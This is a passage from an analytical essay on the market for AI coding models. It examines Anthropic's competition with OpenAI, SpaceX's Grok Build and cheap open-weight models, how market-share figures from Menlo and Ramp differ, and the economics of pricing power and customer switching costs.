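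Microsoft's GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that offers models from several developers, including Anthropic. A programmer who picks Claude in Copilot is Microsoft's customer but also brings in revenue for Anthropic. If that programmer then switches to an OpenAI model, Anthropic loses that revenue even though the programmer hasn't canceled Copilot.

Kimi and Ergo compete for the simpler jobs. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Both can reduce Anthropic's sales without matching Claude on hard problems, because a company can send routine changes to a cheap model and use Claude for the rest. The choice of models from outside China is also growing.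 In October, *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reported new open-weight models from Mistral in France and Reflection AI in the United States.

### When a supplier competes with its customer

Cursor shows how unstable an independent code editor's position is. It began as an editor with AI built in, and its users could choose among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Anthropic earned money from every request that programmers sent to Claude through Cursor. Then Anthropic and OpenAI began selling their own coding agents to the same programmers.

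A model supplier has a cost advantage over the code editors that buy its tokens. Suppose a programmer uses tokens that have a list price of $100 a month and cost Anthropic $50 to process. An editor that pays the list price must charge more than $100 to make a profit. Anthropic can sell its own agent for $80 and still make $30, a price the editor can't match without losing money.

Anthropic would have made $50, however, by selling the same tokens to the editor. Undercutting its own customer makes Anthropic more money only if the editor would otherwise send much of the work to other companies' models. If half of the programmer's requests went to OpenAI's models, Anthropic would make $25 through the editor, less than the $30 from a direct sale. The choice of models that attracted programmers to editors such as Cursor therefore also gave model developers a reason to sell to programmers directly.

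A code editor company can reduce its dependence on outside models by training its own or by joining a company that has one. SpaceX, which owns Grok's maker xAI, bought Cursor and has renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (December 2026). SpaceX now pays Anthropic's price when a Grok Build user chooses Claude, but only for the computing when the user chooses Grok. The incentives have therefore reversed, and SpaceX will presumably steer people toward Grok. Removing Claude altogether would be riskier, since programmers who prefer it could move to Claude Code.

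SpaceX is also one of Anthropic's suppliers. According to PitchBook, Anthropic rents computing from it for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, under a contract that runs to May 2029 but that either side can end on 90 days' notice. PitchBook put xAI's run-rate revenue at $3.2 billion in June, so for now SpaceX would lose more by driving Anthropic away than it could gain from a few months of strong Grok sales. That would change if Grok Build became popular enough to need the chips Anthropic rents.

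### What the market-share figures measure

The best-known statistic about this market, that Anthropic has 54% of enterprise coding, comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at large US companies in November 2025, and the same survey put Anthropic at 40% of spending on language models, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The figures may be accurate, but Menlo benefits from high numbers and chose both the respondents and the questions.

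The statistic has also changed as others repeated it. PitchBook wrote in one place that Claude Code had 54% of enterprise coding and in another that Claude powered 54% of enterprise coding workflows. The 54% is a share of spending, which can differ from the share of work. If a task costs twice as much with Claude as with its rivals, 54% of the spending pays for only 37% of the tasks. The survey is also old for this market. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown more than eightfold since the end of 2025, so most of today's spending began after Menlo's survey.

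Ramp's figures are much newer and come from payments instead of people's answers. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), Ramp's AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product that month. A firm with one $20 subscription therefore counts as much as one that spends $1 million. In October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI division.

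Only 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid for any AI, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of all businesses there paid both. That means nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers on Ramp, and possibly more, were also OpenAI customers. These businesses can favor a rival by using more of a product they already have.

Anthropic's lead is larger in dollars. In the week ending October 23, it received 60.5% of what businesses on Ramp spent on tokens, according to *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) from SaaStr, a publication for software founders. Even if OpenAI had received all the rest, Anthropic would have earned about 1.5 times as much from only slightly more customers.

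Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. Many are startups and technology firms, and large companies tend to manage their spending through other providers such as American Express, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article. Ramp probably also misses much of the AI services that companies buy through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because the cloud company bills for them. GeekPark found that such sales made up about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Ramp also benefits commercially when companies worry about AI costs, because it sells software for controlling them.

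Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the sample, and very different estimates can each be right for the businesses they cover. Ramp's figure for September was 55.9%. Benaich compares this with a US Census Bureau survey that found 19.8% in the spring, and a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization used AI regularly.

| Evidence | Sample | Date | What it measures | Who paid |
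|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures survey | 495 US enterprise decision-makers | November 2025 | Shares of model spending, including coding | Menlo, an Anthropic investor |
| Ramp, adoption | More than 85,000 US businesses | October 2026 | Businesses that made any payment | Ramp |
| Ramp, token spending | Businesses on Ramp | Week ending October 23, 2026 | Dollars spent on tokens | Ramp |
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | Whether an organization uses AI regularly | McKinsey, a consulting firm |
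| Census Bureau survey | Nationally representative US businesses | Two weeks to May 3, 2026 | Whether a business used AI | US government |

Menlo's 54% and Ramp's 60.5%, from eleven months later, measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that Anthropic gained share. Menlo's figure covers coding at large companies and is based on what managers reported, while Ramp's covers every use of tokens in a sample full of startups and is based on bills. Both figures could be correct even if Anthropic's share of coding fell sharply in the meantime.

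Surveys of programmers usually ask which tools people use and accept several answers, so a tool that someone opens twice a month counts the same as one that runs all day. They are good at detecting what programmers have started to try, which may be an early sign of future spending. Some of these surveys come from companies that sell programming tools, so it also matters who publishes them.

Counts of users or tokens are even worse measures of revenue. eMarketer expected only 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT, yet Anthropic's annualized revenue in September was more than 50% larger than OpenAI's. Token counts also rise when prices fall. Kharazian found that AI spending on Ramp grew 1.65% in October while the average price of a token fell 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses bought almost 29% more tokens for nearly the same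 money. A developer of cheap models could therefore gain a large share of the tokens but very little of the revenue.

Dollars spent are the best of these measures for valuing an AI developer, and Ramp's token data are the closest thing to a current count of them. But the data cover only a particular group of customers and don't separate coding from other work.

### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's growth slowed in August and September after a strong July, then recovered in October. SaaStr calculated that the company added $5.4 billion of recorded revenue in the third quarter, 21% less than the $6.8 billion it added in the second.

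AI spending on Ramp slowed at the same time, from 42% growth in July to 1.5% across August and September, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated digest of a TechCrunch article. The top 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Their median spending per employee was $9,873 in July, fell 13% in August and rose to $9,568 in September.

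These figures for the top 1% are not very reliable. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reported a July median of $7,400, and the later figure for the same month was a third higher. Ramp's index grew from some 70,000 businesses to more than 85,000 between the two reports, which may explain the difference. Because the estimate for a single month changed by a third, the 3% decline between July and September is weak evidence that spending fell.

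OpenAI was gaining customers faster than Anthropic during the slowdown. In September, the share of businesses on Ramp that paid OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points, while the share that paid Anthropic rose by 0.25.

Commentators have blamed Anthropic's models, a shortage of computing, cheaper alternatives and the summer for third-quarter revenue rising by less than it did in the second quarter. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic also attributed a loss of about $600 million of third-quarter revenue to lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts, Nolan reported. That is about 42% of the additional $1.44 billion Anthropic needed to match the second quarter's increase. This share assumes customers would have bought just as much at the old prices, and some probably would not have.

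SaaStr attributes most of the drop in spending to lower prices, noting that a task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic didn't release Opus 5.5 until September, so its lower cost can't explain why the heaviest spenders cut back in August.

Mowshowitz blamed three successive versions of Claude Opus (4.7, 4.8 and 5), which people disliked, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Fable, Anthropic's more expensive model, also put off some businesses because Anthropic had to keep its users' data for 30 days. Kharazian, quoted by Syzov, similarly wrote in August that developers were increasingly choosing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and the data rules.

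Test scores would not have predicted that many users would dislike Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In June, according to PitchBook, it had solved 69.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, the standard measure, which is built from real software faults. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 58.6%.

The rise in OpenAI's customer numbers is the best evidence that quality mattered, since a general slump would have hurt both companies. But quality can't be the whole explanation. If businesses had only moved their spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, the total on Ramp would have kept growing, but its growth almost stopped.

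In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026), a finance professor at New York University, added limited computing capacity to the list and also cited OpenAI's gains and a move by some companies to cheaper open models. Anthropic did need more capacity. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, which a company with idle machines would not do. But some of that capacity may have gone to training new models, and buying it would have eased the shortage. Discounts are also hard to explain if Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, unless the newer models needed less computing for each task.

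The evidence of competition from cheap models is weaker so far. Kharazian (2026) warned in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that these models would threaten revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two companies' most advanced models still took 67.7% of AI spending on Ramp in September and 69.5% in October. Cheap models could be doing much more of the work than their share of spending suggests, because they bring in so little money per token. Anthropic's largest price cut on a small model, 90% on Haiku 5.5, came in October, too late to affect the third quarter.

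Summer vacations are a plausible cause, even though AI agents can run without breaks. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, compared businesses' token use with their ordinary card spending on each day of the week. Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. If agents stop when employees leave for the weekend, they probably also stop when employees go on vacation.

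The December holidays had reduced use by about 20% for two weeks, or roughly 3% of a quarter's use. SaaStr estimated that a summer dip would have to be over two and a half times as large to explain Anthropic's gap, which was more than 8% of the quarter's revenue. Vacations spread over July and August could reduce use more than the December holidays did, but probably not that much more. A dip the size of December's would explain about $0.5 billion of the gap.

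Price cuts and vacations together might then explain around three-quarters of the $1.44 billion shortfall, which leaves little for competition to explain. But SaaStr measures the shortfall against a low target. It assumes Anthropic would add only as many dollars in the third quarter as in the second, although until then it had added more each quarter. If revenue had doubled in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second, it would have reached $23.1 billion. Against that target the shortfall is over $6 billion, and the $600 million of price cuts explains about a tenth of it. No company can keep doubling its revenue every quarter, so the right target lies somewhere between the two, and so does the amount left for OpenAI and cheap models to explain.

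The October recovery fits several of these explanations. Vacations were over, and Opus 5.5 was a better model and cheaper to use. Because these changes came within a few weeks of each other, the recovery can't show which one mattered.

### A lead that can vanish, or a market for several winners

Skeptics can point to how quickly the companies' positions have changed. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers on Ramp in April 2026, but by the third quarter OpenAI was growing faster. "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. PitchBook, which is more favorable to Anthropic, expects a lead in test scores to lose half its value in six to twelve months, but argues that companies that have built Claude Code into their testing and release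 systems won't immediately switch when a rival scores higher.

SpaceX may be the next challenger. The share of businesses on Ramp paying its AI division rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, more than Anthropic and OpenAI gained together, and Kharazian thinks SpaceX could repeat Anthropic's rise. But if Ramp now counts Cursor's existing subscribers as SpaceX customers, part of that increase comes from Cursor's change of owner rather than from businesses switching tools.

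The optimistic case is that a lead matters less in a growing market than in a mature one. If a market triples and a developer's share falls from 60% to 40%, its revenue still doubles. Anthropic grew by 47% even in its bad quarter. OpenAI's gains on Ramp came while Anthropic was also gaining customers, and most of Anthropic's customers on Ramp already pay OpenAI too.

That argument depends on the market continuing to grow very fast. At October's rate of 1.65% a month, AI spending on Ramp would grow by about 22% in a year. A developer whose share fell from 60% to 50% in that time would end the year with almost the same revenue. Several companies could still do well in such a market, but not if investors have valued each of them on the expectation that it will grow several times over.

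In October, spending on Anthropic's tokens rose 0.5% on Ramp, while Anthropic reported that its run-rate revenue rose about 14%. These figures are hard to reconcile. Large companies that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft could account for the difference, which would be good news for Anthropic because its growth would depend less on startups. The run-rate could also be based on an unusually strong four weeks.

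## Testing whether an AI developer can hold its prices

A developer that has to cut prices every few months to keep its share of the coding market can still disappoint investors. Pricing power is the ability to keep prices above cost without losing so many customers that profit falls. A developer can have pricing power even when its prices are falling, because its costs may be falling too. If it halves its price after halving its computing costs, it keeps the same percentage margin over those costs.

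The "price of AI" can mean four things. The list price is the developer's published rate per million tokens. The price paid is the list price after discounts and surcharges. The cost of a finished task depends on the price paid, how many tokens the model uses and how often somebody has to redo its work. The price of a fixed capability is the least a customer can pay any developer for work of a given quality. One of these can rise while another falls, so a claim about AI prices is unclear unless it specifies which one.

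### List prices and discounts

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge the same for their best widely available models. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out eight days earlier, and that both are 20% cheaper than their predecessors.

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Input is the text a customer sends, and output is the text the model writes. The Opus price comes from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the Gemini prices come from Google Cloud. Prices for the two cheapest models come from Yotta Labs' vendor blog (2026) and a price tracker, AnotherWrapper's *Gemma 4 31B Pricing* (2026).

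| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | Down from $10 and $50 in November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 | Down from $10 and $50 in November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 | Down from $5 and $25 in September |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Google | $4 | $20 | Up from $2 and $10 on December 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | Unchanged since September |
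| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | Half the price of the model it replaced |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | Google | $0.14 | $0.40 | Price in August |

The price of cached input, which is text the developer has already processed and stored, also matters for coding agents because they reread the same files and conversation at every step. Developers charge much less for cached input than for new text, but their rates differ. Fable's is $0.20 per million tokens, and Astra's is $0.40. Rereading 5 million tokens in a long session therefore costs $1 with Fable and $2 with Astra, although the two models look identically priced.

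Developers rarely reprice a model already on sale. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked the models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can switch models by changing a single setting. Posted prices of closed models, which customers can't download, changed in fewer than 5% of the months the models were on sale.

List prices mostly change when a new model is released. In the cheaper tiers, they have fallen steadily. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimated that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, or fall by 47% and 36% a year respectively. Top-tier prices have been less predictable. According to the technology vendor Everpure, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023,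 and $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. By September 2026, it was charging $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

Many customers pay something other than the list price. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, that model costs half as much for work submitted in batches, 30% less for customers who can wait two hours for an answer, and 40% less for those who can wait eight. Fast mode costs double. The quickest service costs three times the standard rate and will cost six times from March 2027. The model's price will then range from $4 to $48 per million input tokens. Charging more to customers in a hurry suggests some pricing power, though faster service probably also costs more to provide.

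The average price paid also depends on which models customers choose. The average price of a token on Ramp fell 21% in October, which could be because developers cut prices, customers moved to cheaper models, or both. Only price cuts would mean that developers were failing to hold their prices.

### What a finished task costs

A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's changes are good enough to merge into real software projects. Franzen reported that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task on this test at its High effort setting. Opus 5.5 charges half as much per token, but at its Max setting it cost $12.82 a task for nearly the same score, so it must have used almost four times as many tokens.

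Those averages include failed attempts. Opus scored 45.5%. If scores are the share of tasks completed, each usable change cost about $28 with Opus and $15 with Fable, not counting the cost of dealing with failures.

The effort setting controls how long a model works on a problem, and it can affect a customer's bill more than the list price does. Raising Fable from High to Max increased its average cost from $6.72 to $44.70, and it scored lower at Max than at the setting just below. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 37% less than GPT-6 Astra's at High but 40% more at Max, despite the 20% cut in the list price. One drawing per setting is a tiny sample, but it shows that a customer's bill can rise after a price cut.

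These settings also make it hard to trust developers' comparisons with their rivals. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). Since the two models have the same list prices, Fable must have used roughly 20 times as many tokens. If it ran at Max, a lower setting might have removed much of the difference in cost. In OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models on FrontierCode, Sol scored within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Sol may therefore threaten Astra's price as much as any Anthropic model does.

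### The falling price of a fixed capability

Zhang and colleagues estimated that the price of a given quality of output on OpenRouter falls by about 70% a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a faster fall of 80% to 90% a year between April 2024 and November 2025 in the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range. In its example, one model needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. By December, another needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI warned that such estimates may be too high, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than their general ability would suggest.

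Prices fall fastest for the newest AI abilities. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The price of achieving a score in the top group fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom group.

A developer can survive these price falls if its own costs drop as quickly. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sellers can't mark up much. They attributed about a threefold fall each year to more efficient software and model design, more than to cheaper chips or competition. If that is right, prices fell mostly because the same work needed less computing, and that need not reduce margins.

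Customers' bills haven't fallen by 80% a year, because customers keep moving to better models. The cost of running the newest models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as the models grew and worked longer on each question. Developers have so far made money by selling capabilities that nobody could buy a year earlier, and the price of last year's capabilities has mattered less.

### When a better model is worth its price

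Whether a customer should pay more for a better model depends on how much mistakes cost. In a hypothetical example, a strong model costs $5 a task and fails 15% of the time, a cheap one costs $0.50 and fails 35% of the time, and an engineer has to fix every failure.

average cost per task = price of the attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure

| Cost of a failure | Total with the strong model | Total with the cheap model |
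|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.50 | $4.00 |
| $22.50 | $8.38 | $8.38 |
| $40 | $11.00 | $14.50 |

The strong model costs $4.50 more per attempt and fails 20 percentage points less often, so it saves money when a failure costs more than $22.50 ($4.50 ÷ 0.20). That is fifteen minutes' work for an engineer who costs $90 an hour, and many software faults take longer than that just to find.

The formula also gives the highest price the seller can charge for the strong model. If each failure costs $40, the strong model saves the customer money at any price below $8.50. Suppose the cheap model then improves and fails only 25% of the time, while the strong model stays the same. The limit drops to $4.50, and the seller can no longer charge $5.

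A customer can also use both models. If automated tests catch failures before an engineer sees them, the customer can try the cheap model first and send only the tasks it fails to the strong one. Suppose the cheap model fails every task the strong one would fail. The average cost per task is then $0.50 for the first attempt, $1.75 for the strong model's attempts at the 35% of tasks that remain, and $6 for an engineer to fix the last 15%. That totals $8.25, compared with $11 for using the strong model alone, and the strong model's seller collects $1.75 per task instead of $5.

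Anthropic sells a version of this arrangement itself. According to Franzen, a cheaper model can consult Fable when it gets stuck. Anthropic then keeps the customer's whole bill, but the bill is smaller. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also recommends Opus 5.5, at half Fable's price, as the starting point for most everyday coding and office work.

A price premium is safest where mistakes are expensive, hard to catch automatically, and still much more common with cheap models. Programming only partly meets these conditions. A fault in a bank's payment system can cost far more than $22.50, but the automated tests that made coding a good first market for AI also make it easy for customers to try a cheap model before paying for an expensive one.

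### JPMorgan's doubts about Anthropic's prices

In September 2025, JPMorgan's analysts doubted that Anthropic could keep charging so much more than its rivals. Its API cost about eight times as much as similar products from Google and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Premium Pricing Is at Risk, JPMorgan Analysts Say* (2025). Customers were watching their costs, and the analysts questioned whether Anthropic's models were different enough to justify the gap.

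Within a year the price gap with OpenAI had closed, as Anthropic cut its prices and OpenAI raised its own. Everpure calculated that the price of Opus fell 67% between versions 4.1 and 4.6. It then stayed at $5 for input and $25 for output through Opus 5, according to eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, OpenAI's comparable model, GPT-5.5, cost $5 for input and $30 for output, according to Finout (2026). That was four times GPT-5's input price and three times its output price.

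JPMorgan was right that the premium wouldn't last, but Anthropic kept growing after losing it. After a two-thirds price cut, a company must sell three times as much to earn the same revenue, and Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. OpenAI's price increases suggest that customers will pay more for a better model, though it is impossible to tell how much of the increase they would have accepted without the improvement.

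According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately matched their prices at $10 and $50 in September 2026 to avoid a price war that would hurt their margins just before they went public. Matching prices are weak evidence of a motive, since close competitors selling similar products often end up charging the same. Anthropic then cut Fable's price in the month it listed its shares, and OpenAI followed within eight days. If each company expects the other to match any cut, neither gains much by cutting deeply, which could keep prices up without any agreement between them.

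Google could start a price war more easily than any other rival, but so far it has chosen not to. It sold Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at half price until the end of November, paying the discount as credits, and didn't extend the promotion. At full price, Carbon still costs half as much per token as Fable or Astra, but the same as Opus 5.5.

### Cheap models and complaints about the bill

*The short seller's argument* (Chakravorti, June 2026) makes the skeptics' case that open-weight models are pushing down the price of running AI by an estimated 30% to 50% a year, which limits the margin any developer can defend. That decline is slower than the 70% that Zhang and colleagues measured. A developer whose software became three times as efficient every year could match a 50% price cut and still keep a larger share of each dollar of revenue.

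Open-weight models most threaten a developer's prices on easy tasks. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and middling prices, while closed models still had the lowest error rates. Fable costs 57 times as much as Gemma for input and 100 times as much for output. A company has little reason to pay that much to sort emails into folders, but it can't use Gemma instead if it needs Fable to move a large program to a new system.

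Zhang and colleagues also found that when a leading model lost revenue share on OpenRouter, newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of it, and price competition explained almost none. OpenRouter's customers can leave more easily than most, so they are probably more likely than most to chase low prices. But the finding probably understates the role of price. Developers rarely reprice old models, so most price competition comes through new ones, and the study counts a new model that wins customers with a low price as a newer rival, not as price competition.

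Many companies complained about their AI bills in 2026. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far," Axios reported. The same article cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. Most of the companies may still have saved more than that, and cutting costs is only one reason to buy AI.

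Axios also repeated a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. If the story is true, the client was one of Anthropic's largest customers. The top five each spent an average of about $160 million a month in the first half of the year, roughly a third of that amount.

Complaints like these matter to investors only if they change what customers buy. Growth did slow in the third quarter, and Anthropic gave up about $600 million of revenue to lower prices and discounts. That was 3.5% of the quarter's sales, a modest concession for a company whose customers were said to be so unhappy.

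### Subscriptions that may lose money

Some of today's demand may depend on prices below cost. Forrester argued in June that developers were still subsidizing some AI use and that investors in a listed company wouldn't accept the subsidies for long. Subsidies are most likely in flat monthly plans, because the developer's costs rise with every token while the customer's payment stays the same.

The top 5% of Claude Code users on Anthropic's enterprise plan spend up to $1,500 a month. PitchBook estimates Anthropic's gross margin at 44%, which implies that serving $1,500 of use costs about $840. If a freelancer on the $200 Max plan used that much, Anthropic would lose $640 a month. It would break even on a subscriber who used about $357 worth a month. The cost may be lower, since 44% is a company-wide average and metered sales are probably more profitable than subscriptions. Many subscribers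 also use very little, and their fees help cover the heavy users.

Developers can limit such losses without raising the advertised price. Since July 20, Anthropic's Max subscribers have been able to use Fable for up to half of their weekly limit at no extra charge, while Pro subscribers must buy credits at API rates, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026). For a Pro subscriber who wants the best model, that amounts to a price increase. It carries some risk because OpenAI includes its Astra model in ChatGPT plans at no extra charge, as Yotta Labs noted. Anthropic's prospectus also lists changing usage limits as a business risk, Rijo found.

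Even if flat plans lose money, they are a fairly small part of Anthropic's sales, at roughly $3 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI is more exposed to such losses because it has around 50 million subscribers.

Forrester expected going public to push prices up quickly. Anthropic has since cut the list prices of Opus and Fable by 20%, so either the subsidies were smaller than Forrester thought, costs fell quickly, or competition forced the cuts.

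### Scarce computing and cheaper tasks

A company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to cut prices. Anthropic was so short of computing capacity in the third quarter that it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term supply. Everpure said a lack of computing was holding back AI and noted that the prices of leading models rose in 2026, although maturing technologies normally get cheaper. The shortage also helps developers compete with open-weight models, because the companies that run those models have to rent chips too.

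This support will weaken as new data centers open. Developers have ordered hundreds of billions of dollars of future computing, and if demand grows more slowly than capacity, they will have idle machines and a strong reason to discount. Anthropic cut prices during the shortage, which suggests that scarcity wasn't its only concern even in 2026.

Greater efficiency is a more lasting way to hold margins. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut what customers pay per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The list price fell by 20%, so the rest of the saving must come from using roughly 25% fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens also means less computing for Anthropic, so that part of the cut needn't reduce its margin. But the lower list price leaves the margin intact only if each token also became at least 20% cheaper to serve.

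OpenAI describes its progress in similar terms. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Lower list prices for ordinary input and output can account for only 20 percentage points of that saving, so most of it must come from less work per task or cheaper cached text. But when both companies become more efficient at the same time, customers may get most of the benefit, because each company has to pass on its savings to keep up with the other.

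### Whether use grows fast enough

Lower prices can still bring in more revenue if customers buy enough extra work. If the cost of a task falls 40%, customers must run 67% more tasks to spend as much as before. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* argues that low prices have opened up uses that were unaffordable a year ago, because a company can now process huge numbers of documents or messages for a fraction of a cent each.

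Use of OpenRouter has grown nearly 14,000-fold so far. In February 2024 its customers used 12 billion tokens a week, and by October 2026 they were using 164 trillion. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year. A leading model lost 96% of its share of that revenue in that time, but the median one still on sale a year later was earning only 8% less than before.

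But OpenRouter has grown faster than the industry, which makes that result look better. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the same model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78% if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue. On Ramp in October, extra use only just made up for cheaper tokens. One month of data can't show how customers respond to prices, but an investor who expects revenue to multiply needs use to grow by much more than it takes to offset lower prices.

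Whether an AI developer can hold its prices over several years depends on whether customers keep wanting better models. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on work that today's models already do well enough. If the price of models of that quality falls 70% a year, the same work will cost $9 million a year after two years, and the company would have to do about 11 times as much of it to spend the same amount. A customer with harder problems to solve might keep spending $100 million a year on whatever model is best at the time.

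Among OpenRouter's customers, a leading model's share of programming use halves in nine weeks as customers move to something newer. In translation, a leading model's share doesn't decline, probably because an older model is already good enough. Programmers' demand for new models lets OpenAI and Anthropic charge $40 per million output tokens, and it also gives each company a chance to win the other's customers every few months.

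## Estimating what it costs a customer to leave

Programmers often move to a better model within weeks, but the better model may come from the developer they already use. Whether they stay with that developer depends partly on switching costs, which are everything a customer must spend, risk or give up to move to a rival. High switching costs would help Anthropic or OpenAI keep customers while its model was second best, and might let it charge more than a rival with an equally good product.

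### Why lock-in doesn't guarantee a profit

The economists Paul Klemperer and Joseph Farrell developed much of the theory of how companies compete when customers find it costly to leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarizes two of the main results. Klemperer showed that switching costs give a company power over its existing customers. Farrell and Carl Shapiro found that companies therefore invest in winning customers and profit from them later.

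In a simple example, two identical suppliers can each serve a customer for $100 a year, and the customer would lose $30 by changing supplier. In the second year the rival can't charge less than $100 without losing money, so the current supplier can charge almost $130. Both suppliers can foresee that $30 profit, so they compete for the customer by cutting their first-year prices until the price reaches $70. Over the two years the winner collects about $200 and spends $200, so it makes no profit even though the customer is locked in.

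If one supplier has a better product in the first year, however, it can win the customer at $100 or more and still charge $130 in the second year, after the rival has caught up. Lock-in is therefore worth most to a company that wins customers with a technical lead instead of a low price. Anthropic seems to have won API customers this way, since its API cost far more than similar products in 2025. Its flat-rate subscriptions look more like an attempt to win customers with a low price, if heavy users cost more to serve than they pay.

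xAI used low prices to win customers in August 2025, when it released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. The model was free in Roo Code, a popular coding application, and gained a huge share of use within a week, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. xAI would have to earn that money back from the same users later, and they could leave as easily as they came.

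Raising prices on existing customers is also unattractive while a market is growing fast. A developer with one list price can't raise it for existing customers without discouraging new ones. Falling list prices therefore don't prove that customers can leave easily. Developers may be waiting for growth to slow before they use whatever pricing power they have.

### How much more a supplier can charge

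A firm spends $10 million a year on a coding agent, and a rival offers an equally good one. The firm expects to choose again in two years, when newer models will have changed the comparison, so any saving from switching would last two years.

highest premium = cost of moving ÷ (yearly bill with the rival × years until the next choice)

If moving costs $1 million, the current supplier can charge at most 5% more than the rival ($1 million ÷ $20 million). If moving costs $5 million, it can charge 25% more. Beyond those limits, the firm saves money by leaving. The limits depend heavily on how long the saving would last:

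| Cost of moving | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| $5 million | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Rapid progress can discourage customers from changing suppliers, because a firm that expects to move again in six months has little time to recover the cost of moving. This assumes that every move costs the same. If $800,000 of the first $1 million pays for software that makes it easy to change models, the next move costs only $200,000, and the six-month limit falls from 20% to 4%.

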